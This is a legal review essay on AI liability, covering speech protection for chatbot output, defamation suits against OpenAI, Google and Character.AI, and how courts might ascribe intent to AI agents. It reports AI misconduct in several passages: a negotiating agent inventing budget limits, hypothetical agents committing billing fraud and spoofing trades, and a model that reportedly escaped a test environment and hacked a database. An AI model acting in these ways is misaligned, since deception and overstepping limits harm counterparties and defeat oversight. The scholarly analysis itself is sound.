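Peter Salib, in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024), reaches the opposite conclusion by elimination. He argues that speech requires someone communicating a thought. The designer of *Papers, Please*, a video game about a border guard in a totalitarian state, built the game to convey a message. GPT-4 can describe the mating habits of the western corn rootworm, but it is very unlikely that any engineer at OpenAI had a message about rootworms. Salib compares an answer that happens to match an engineer's beliefs to a stopped watch showing the right time. Users aren't speaking through the answers either, because they ask to get something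 they hadn't thought of. The program has no constitutional rights. A corporation's speech rights come from the people in it, so the corporation isn't speaking if none of them is.

Salib then supplies the argument about listeners that Ayres and Balkin's treatment lacks. He says speakers and listeners seem to have equal protection because in most cases both have rights, so judging the strength of a listener's right alone requires a case where the speaker has none. His main example is *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), in which the government had kept out a Belgian Marxist whom American academics had invited to speak. The academics had a First Amendment interest in hearing him, but the Supreme Court held that a "legitimate and bona fide" reason was enough to override it. If AI output has only this weaker protection, the safeguards of *Sullivan* and *Gertz* no longer apply to it, because the government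 may chill a speaker without rights.

That would allow much more than Ayres and Balkin ask for. If *Gertz* did not apply either, even strict liability for a chatbot's falsehoods might be constitutional. Salib is mainly concerned with safety regulation, such as limits on output that would help someone make a chemical weapon, and he wants lawmakers to have broad discretion.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein reads *Kleindienst* as a case about the government's special power over immigration. Salib has a good reply in *Bridges v. Wixon*, another immigration case, where the Court gave strong protection to a foreign union organizer whom the government wanted to deport over communist publications. The organizer was already in the United States and so had speech rights of his own. But Salib's cases concern a visa, a deportation and interviews with prisoners, which makes them weak support for a rule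 about a source that people consult every day on almost any subject.

Part of the disagreement is about how much control companies have over their models' output. Salib stresses that a model's makers can't specify its answers or predict them in any detail, while Volokh stresses how much they can steer. Ayres and Balkin's proposal to hold companies liable for careless design depends on a good deal of steering being possible. But the more control a company has, the more it resembles an editor with speech rights, even as its failures become easier to call careless. Ayres and Balkin could perhaps avoid this problem because a company can reduce how often its model's output includes false claims of criminal convictions without choosing which opinions appear there. A duty limited to reducing such errors would look more like product safety than editing.

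### What courts have decided so far

The speech question came up in Florida after a 14-year-old user of Character.AI, a service that offers conversations with invented characters, killed himself. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, which argued that the First Amendment barred her claims. On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the federal district court for the Middle District of Florida refused to dismiss most of the suit. She allowed the company to invoke its users' right to receive speech, but she was not prepared to hold, at that early stage, that the chatbot's output was speech. She also treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design rather than about the ideas its characters expressed. An age check is clearly part of the design, but a filter on what a character may tell a teenager is harder to classify.

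The classification matters because calling a chatbot a product brings in a well-developed body of product liability law, as George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) explains. FIRE, a free speech group, urged immediate appellate review in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) so that a higher court could decide how far the First Amendment applies. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026. Conway's ruling supports Ayres and Balkin's comparison of chatbots to products, but Garcia's case wasn't a defamation suit by a public figure, so the ruling has no bearing on whether the law can drop the actual malice requirement.

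*Walters v. OpenAI*, the defamation suit that Ayres and Balkin cite, ended two days before Conway's ruling. Judge Tracie Cason of the Superior Court in Gwinnett County, Georgia, had earlier let it proceed in a one-page order, according to Law360's *OpenAI Must Face Defamation Suit From Ga. Radio Host*. On May 19, 2025, after the two sides had gathered evidence, she ruled for OpenAI without a trial. The only person known to have received the false accusation was Frederick Riehl, a journalist who also sat on the board of the Second Amendment Foundation. Riehl had seen OpenAI's warnings and knew within 90 minutes that the accusation was false, according to *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog that quotes the order at length. Cason held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position wouldn't have taken the answer as fact. Walters also admitted that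 he had suffered no actual damages.

Either of those points could have ended the case, but Cason ruled on fault too. Walters argued that it was negligent to release a program that OpenAI knew would hallucinate. She answered that this would be strict liability, because even a careful developer could then not operate a language model at all. Walters had offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done differently, and he didn't rebut testimony from OpenAI's expert that the company's efforts to prevent such errors were "industry-leading." Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) explains that a plaintiff who couldn't show negligence couldn't meet the more demanding test of actual malice either.

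Cason compared OpenAI to a publisher, whereas Ayres and Balkin would compare it to a product designer. On this evidence, Walters would also have lost under their test, because he identified no precaution that OpenAI had failed to take. Cason's answer to the hallucination argument also weighs against their presumption that a program intends whatever is foreseeable, because that presumption, too, comes close to strict liability.

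The ruling suggests some problems with reasonable care as a standard. Eric Goldman's blog points out that OpenAI is large enough to more or less set the industry standard, so it will probably always meet it, while smaller companies may not. Cason also gave disclaimers more weight than Ayres and Balkin would. AEI, a Washington think tank, welcomes this as an incentive for companies to be open about their products' flaws. A case in which the reader trusted the answer and had never seen ChatGPT make a mistake would better test how much a disclaimer can do.

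The third case is further from a conclusion. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Google over 22 statements that its AI tools allegedly generated between August and October 2025. They included accusations of rape, a 2001 assault conviction and a guilty plea over a shooting. Google does not contend that any of them is true. Starbuck had complained publicly about Google's earlier chatbot, Bard, in December 2023, and Google's legal department received letters from him on July 31 and August 12, 2025, before any of the 22 statements. (He had brought a similar suit against Meta, which he later dropped, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026).)

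On July 24, 2026, Adams denied Google's motion to dismiss. To survive such a motion in Delaware, plaintiffs need only show that they could possibly succeed if their allegations are true. Adams relied on established defamation law and said the motion did not require her to address the novel issues. Google had assumed, for the purposes of the motion, that AI output can be defamatory. Starbuck accepted that he is a public figure, so Adams applied the ordinary actual malice rule. He must eventually show that the particular people at Google responsible for the statements acted with actual malice.

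His best argument is the one Volokh described in 2023, in which a company learns of a falsehood and does nothing. Adams hadn't seen the letters, but she thought it possible that they listed the same 22 statements and reached the people who police the output, and that those people did nothing. Google objected that the letters had gone to its lawyers, not its engineers. She replied that there is very little case law on who is responsible for an AI program's statements, and that building such a program is a team effort. Ayres and Balkin want to make this sort of inquiry unnecessary. Under their test, the letters would be evidence that Google had been careless in maintaining its system.

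Starbuck also has a stranger theory, which is the focus of Calvert (2026), in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*. Google's AI allegedly told him that it had a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google executives dislike, and that it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. Google replied that he can't call the program a habitual liar and also rely on its confessions. Adams called the theory sensational but left it for discovery, when the two sides exchange evidence. Google's records should show whether the figure has any basis. If it doesn't, Starbuck may struggle to prove that anyone else saw the 22 statements. Apart from general references to his children and colleagues, he mentions only two people, both unnamed, who approached him about claims from Google's AI.

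Adams also counted the allegation that the AI made up its sources in Starbuck's favor. In a case against a newspaper, that is strong evidence of actual malice, because a reporter who invents a source knows that it's invented. But a language model can make up an article without anyone at the company knowing. If a court drew the same inference at trial, it would in effect ascribe a state of mind to Google based on what its program made up, which is close to Ayres and Balkin's ascribed intention. Adams does not cite them, and Starbuck did not ask her to replace actual malice with reasonable care. Neither the judge in his case nor the judge in Walters's treated carelessness alone as enough for a public figure to win.

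## How have later writers used and disputed the claim that AI lacks intentions?

At least four later works cite Ayres and Balkin's essay, but only in footnotes. Two reject the claim that AI programs lack intentions, or at least deny that it matters much. The others focus more on what the claim implies for criminal law and for the choice between negligence and strict liability.

### Intention as a disposition

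In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues argue that developers should have to build AI agents that refuse illegal orders, at least in high-stakes settings such as government. In a footnote, they cite Ayres and Balkin as raising the objection that a program without mental states could never break a law that requires one. To some extent the two sides are describing different machines, since Ayres and Balkin limited their claim to the programs of 2024, while O'Keefe and colleagues have in mind future agents that can do anything on a computer as well as a human expert can.

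Their main reply is that many of the mental states in legal rules are plausibly functional, meaning that what matters is their role in behavior, not how they feel. On this view, an intention is largely a plan or disposition to do what furthers some end and avoid what would frustrate it. Developers arguably try to create such dispositions when they train a model on human feedback. A court could accept all this without deciding whether the model is conscious.

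A court would still need evidence of what an AI program knew or intended. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that a program could count as knowing whatever someone typed into it during the task, and perhaps whatever appeared often in its training data. Evidence of its intent would include instructions from the developer and the user, as well as its chain of thought, the text in which many models work through a problem before answering. If the program writes there that an action will have a certain result, a court could infer that it knew this. But the text may not reflect how the model arrived at its answer, so they warn against treating an innocent-looking record as proof of innocence. They would let judges and juries weigh all of this evidence together, as one scholar has proposed for corporations, which also lack minds.

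This approach could have the odd effect of helping well-documented public figures argue actual malice in defamation cases. Suppose a chatbot invents a conviction for a senator, though its training data included thousands of accurate accounts of the senator's career. A court might say that the program's output contradicted facts in its training data, which looks something like knowing falsehood. A private person who hardly appears in the training data couldn't make that argument, but usually needs to prove only negligence. The senator would still have to persuade the court to attribute the program's knowledge to the company, and existing law requires actual malice in the people responsible for a statement.

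O'Keefe and colleagues also point out that objective standards aren't purely objective, because courts applying a reasonableness test often ask what the person actually knew. A driver who knows the brakes are failing has to take more care than one who doesn't. This causes little trouble for Ayres and Balkin as long as the court is judging a company's engineers, who can know things. It would be a problem if a court asked what a reasonable program would have done.

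O'Keefe and colleagues would consider doing without a test for an AI agent's mental state if nobody can find a workable one. An agent would then commit a special version of an offense if it did the prohibited act when a reasonable person, with the same information and abilities, would have expected the harm. This is an objective standard much like Ayres and Balkin's, except that it applies to the agent instead of the company.

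The two proposals differ most in who has the duty. O'Keefe and colleagues borrow Ayres and Balkin's rule that nobody should get a lighter duty of care by replacing a human with an AI agent, again in a footnote. But they use it to support placing legal duties on the agents themselves, which Ayres and Balkin don't propose. They argue that an agent can have duties without having rights, so the law could do this whether or not it recognizes AI systems as legal persons. Balkin had argued in an earlier article that people who criticize an algorithm are really criticizing those who made and used it, "the Rabbi, not the Golem." O'Keefe and colleagues reply that we blame the stabber and not the knife, but if a knife could detect an imminent murder and retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so.

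Developers and users would remain responsible for making sure their agents follow the law. The duty on the agent matters most where suing people afterward does little good. For example, immunity rules often protect governments and officials from damages. In one scenario in the article, AI agents hack a self-driving campaign bus and steer it off a bridge, killing everyone on board. Agents built to refuse the order would have prevented the deaths, which even a successful lawsuit could not undo.

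### Two experiments on persistence and bluffing

In *The Phantom Agent* (2026), Gervais and Nay cite Ayres and Balkin as an example of "metaphysical denial," the view that AI has no mental states, so it can't have intentions and responsibility must always trace back to a human. In another footnote on the next page, they cite Ayres and Balkin's two strategies as evidence that the law often deals with intent without examining mental states. The label is unfair, since Ayres and Balkin want courts to presume that a program has intentions where a legal rule requires them. Gervais and Nay also trace responsibility back to humans.

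In their view, legal intent is a tool for allocating responsibility, and courts should ask whether treating a program's conduct as intentional would serve the particular rule at issue. They propose five factors:

- how far the program acts on its own initiative;
- whether it keeps pursuing a goal when it meets obstacles;
- whether its design leads people to rely on it;
- how hard its behavior is to explain;
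- how risky the setting is.

The same program might meet the threshold in tort and not in criminal law.

They report two experiments, which mainly bear on initiative and persistence. In one, an AI agent had to build a small web server that checks users' identities, while the test environment introduced missing software, file permission errors, network conflicts and corrupted settings in random order and at varying severity. Over fifty trials the agent never switched to a different goal, even when it gave up. It hardly ever repeated a failed command, and usually tried another method. It succeeded more often when all four kinds of failure were active than when the trouble was mild, apparently because small fixes were hopeless and it had to start again, sometimes in another programming language. In several of the trials counted as giving up, it had written complete code that the broken environment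 couldn't run.

In the other experiment, two agents negotiated a software license. One had instructions to keep costs down and obtain the source code, and the other to maximize revenue and protect its intellectual property. Neither had a contract template or advice on tactics. All one hundred sessions ended in agreement, typically in under half the permitted exchanges. The agents produced contract terms that weren't in their instructions, opened with extreme offers, and cited budget ceilings and cost constraints that nobody had given them.

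Gervais and Nay treat persistence and changes of tactics as signs of purpose, because courts infer purpose from the same behavior in people. They don't claim to have shown consciousness or moral agency, and they note that the experiments cover only some kinds of behavior in controlled conditions. They don't name the model or report its success rates, so readers can't tell how much better it did under extreme conditions. The experiments also included no human or simpler program for comparison. The agent in the first experiment had only one task, so it isn't very surprising that it didn't drift to another. Its changes of method are better evidence of purpose, since a crude program would just retry the same one. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, designed and ran the experiments and first evaluated the results, with little human steering. Gervais and Nay count that as more evidence of autonomy,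 but it also makes independent checking more important.

The negotiation results are harder to interpret. Gervais and Nay describe the invented budget ceilings as strategic misrepresentation. But if the agent had no real budget figure, it had none to conceal, and the ceilings could be hallucinations that happened to help its side. Telling a lie from a hallucination requires some idea of whether the agent meant to deceive, which is the point in dispute. Neither experiment bears much on Ayres and Balkin's main example, because a chatbot that invents a list of crimes by B isn't overcoming obstacles in order to harm B.

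### How much depends on the disagreement

For many civil claims, very little depends on whether an AI program has intentions. If a firm's purchasing software agrees to a bad price, Ayres and Balkin would hold the firm to the contract, and so would Gervais and Nay. If a plaintiff has to prove only negligence, the court looks at the care the company took, without deciding what the program intended.

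Fraud is different because it usually requires a knowing falsehood. Suppose a seller sues a buyer whose negotiating agent made up a budget ceiling. Under agency law, as Gervais and Nay describe it, a principal generally answers for misrepresentations that an agent makes within its authority. The buyer could therefore be liable even if everyone at the firm had been honest and careful. Under Ayres and Balkin's objective standard, the court would ask whether the firm took reasonable care in training and supervising the agent, and a careful firm would win. (Their own comparison of AI users to principals might support the seller, though.)

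The argument about intention matters in practice mainly where the law treats deliberate wrongs more harshly than careless ones. These are also the cases where Ayres and Balkin's two strategies can conflict.

### When the two strategies give different answers

When courts ascribe intention to a program, they treat it as intending whatever was reasonably foreseeable. Under the objective standard, a foreseeable result matters only if the people behind the program were careless about it. Ayres and Balkin call the two strategies "mirror images" and say that courts should ascribe intention "where necessary," but they don't explain when that is.

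Presuming intention could greatly increase what an AI company owes in copyright damages. Suppose a company installs a good filter against copied song lyrics, knowing that it will miss a few, and over time the model reproduces 1,000 registered songs. If a court treats the program as having intended every foreseeable copy and attributes that intention to the company, the maximum for willful infringement, at $150,000 per work, is $150 million. If the court asks only whether the filter was reasonable, the company qualifies for the safe harbor and owes nothing. Ayres and Balkin clearly want the second result, but their presumption of intention would give the songwriters' lawyers an argument for the first.

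One way to reconcile the strategies is to ascribe intention only where negligence can't take its place, as in forming a contract. That would settle most civil cases. Criminal law is harder because many serious crimes require knowledge or purpose, and a court can't substitute carelessness for either.

Peterson and Nolette (2025) are both at the law firm Wiley Rein, where Peterson defends companies against government enforcement. They give two hypothetical examples in *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* (scienter is another word for mens rea). In the first, a struggling hospital uses an AI agent to assign billing codes and invoice the federal government, and instructs it to maximize receipts and avoid breaking the law. After several months, the agent determines that the hospital needs more money to survive and starts using false codes that increase the payments. Health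 care fraud carries up to ten years in prison, but only for someone who acts "knowingly and willfully."

The other example is a small trading firm whose agent is supposed to obey securities law. Its programming includes a version of the U.S. Code from before 2010, when Congress explicitly outlawed spoofing. Spoofers mislead other traders by placing bids or offers they intend to cancel. The agent concludes that spoofing is legal and does it on a large scale. This too is a felony with a maximum sentence of ten years.

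Peterson and Nolette think the people at the hospital and the trading firm were negligent at worst, for not catching the errors. Imprisoning them for that would conflict with due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair treatment. Courts generally require proof of some personal blame before imprisoning someone, and being in charge of the wrongdoer isn't enough. An Iowa appeals court reasoned that a person can be criminally liable for someone else's act only if the penalty is slight, the conviction carries no damaging stigma, and the person was at least negligent. A felony conviction for fraud would fail that test however careless the hospital's managers had been.

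Even if the law treated the agent as intending to defraud the government, prosecutors would still have to show why the managers were to blame. Convicting the hospital itself is also difficult, because corporate criminal liability depends on the wrongful intent of specific employees.

Due process permits some crimes of carelessness. Peterson and Nolette suggest that legislatures could lower the mental state required for some crimes to negligence or gross negligence. Legislatures could also extend a doctrine that already makes corporate officers strictly liable for misdemeanor violations of federal food and drug law. Until then, Peterson and Nolette expect prosecutors to rely more on civil statutes, some of which double or triple the damages. Here their footnotes cite Ayres and Balkin for applying objective standards to the people and companies that use AI agents. The proposal probably works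 best in civil cases, since a civil judgment doesn't send anyone to prison.

They also expect an agent's intent to be mostly impossible to determine. O'Keefe and colleagues are more optimistic, and the hospital example supports their view. If the recorded reasoning showed that the agent noted that receipts had to rise and then chose the false codes, a jury would have little trouble understanding what it was doing, though the record would not prove the managers' state of mind.

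Gervais and Nay look for a guilty mind in the decision to deploy the agent. Someone who consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk is reckless, and the more evidence there is that agents find unexpected ways to reach their goals, the harder it becomes for managers to say they didn't know. Managers who deliberately avoid finding out how an agent behaves may be willfully blind, which the law treats as equivalent to knowledge. This approach fits due process better than Ayres and Balkin's because it still requires a human being to have a guilty mind. It wouldn't cover every case, since recklessness falls short of what the health care fraud statute requires, and the hospital's managers had at least told the agent to obey the law. Gervais and Nay would add narrow new offenses for exposing people to unjustifiable danger, and otherwise keep criminal law as a last resort.

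### Negligence or strict liability

Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), describes California's Assembly Bill 316, a 2025 statute, as barring defendants from avoiding civil liability by arguing that an AI acted on its own. The plaintiff still has to prove whatever the claim requires, such as a lack of reasonable care.

That rule would matter when an AI causes harm that nobody ordered. Ramakrishnan mentions a July 2026 incident in which an OpenAI model escaped from a contained test environment and hacked another company's online database. In a suit over such an attack under California law, the developer couldn't use the model's autonomy as a defense, and a negligence claim would depend on the developer's safeguards, not the model's intentions.

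Ayres and Balkin leave open whether companies should be liable for harm like this only if they were negligent. Their economic argument, that companies should internalize the costs of the risks they impose, seems to favor strict liability. Under negligence, a careful company pays nothing for the harm its program still causes, so the victims bear the cost. Yet they choose a standard of reasonable care for defamation and copyright.

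Ramakrishnan, a Yale colleague of Ayres and Balkin and a coauthor of *Law-Following AI*, gives a fuller defense of negligence. Most scholars of AI liability have been hostile to it, and Ramakrishnan lists Ayres and Balkin among the exceptions in a footnote. The main argument is that strict liability makes a developer pay for all the harm an activity causes, although the developer collects only part of the benefit. For example, users might ask a model about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. If the developer has to pay whenever someone uses an answer for self-harm, it will probably make the model refuse too often. Under negligence, it pays only if giving the answer was unjustified.

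Ramakrishnan also values negligence for its breadth. Foundation models have so many uses that developers can't foresee every kind of misuse, which makes the risks of strict liability hard to insure. Product liability mostly covers things that companies sell or distribute, so it could miss harm from a stolen model or one that a company uses only internally. The duty of reasonable care can cover both.

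Gabriel Weil, a defender of strict liability whom Ramakrishnan quotes, replies that governments can reward the wider benefits directly, with grants, tax credits or prizes. Developers would pay for all the harm and still have reason to do useful work. Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy wouldn't change a developer's decision about whether its model should answer medical questions. The developer would receive the same grant either way, and refusing would still save it money. Only a subsidy for particular kinds of answers would help, and it would be very hard to run.

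That answer works well where a model's behavior is useful to most people and harmful to a few, but it is weaker where the behavior has no value to anyone, as when a chatbot urges a user to commit suicide. Ramakrishnan accepts that the family in such a case perhaps shouldn't have to prove fault. Gervais and Nay go further. They think negligence will often be unrealistic to prove when systems are opaque and operate on a large scale, and they suggest mandatory insurance or shared compensation funds.

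Ramakrishnan would instead adjust negligence law in two ways. One is to have courts recognize a duty to take care not to release agents that do things the law would treat as intentional torts or crimes if the agents were legal persons. Developers generally have no duty to avoid causing purely financial or emotional harm, so a customer cheated by a carelessly built sales agent may have no negligence claim.

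The other change would let a plaintiff take a case to a jury without further evidence that the developer was careless, if the model had clearly malfunctioned. Mark Walters lost his suit against OpenAI partly because he had no evidence of what a reasonable publisher would have done differently. If courts had applied this rule to defamation, the invented embezzlement accusation might have been enough on that point, but he would still have lost on other grounds.

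Ramakrishnan suggests several tests for a malfunction, one of which is whether the same behavior would be an intentional tort or a crime if a human did it. This test could bring intention back into negligence law. An AI sales agent that gives a customer false information may be cheating or may have made an error, and a human would be guilty of fraud only for cheating. To apply the test, a court would probably have to ask whether the falsehood served the goal the company had given the agent, which is close to the functional inquiry O'Keefe and colleagues recommend.
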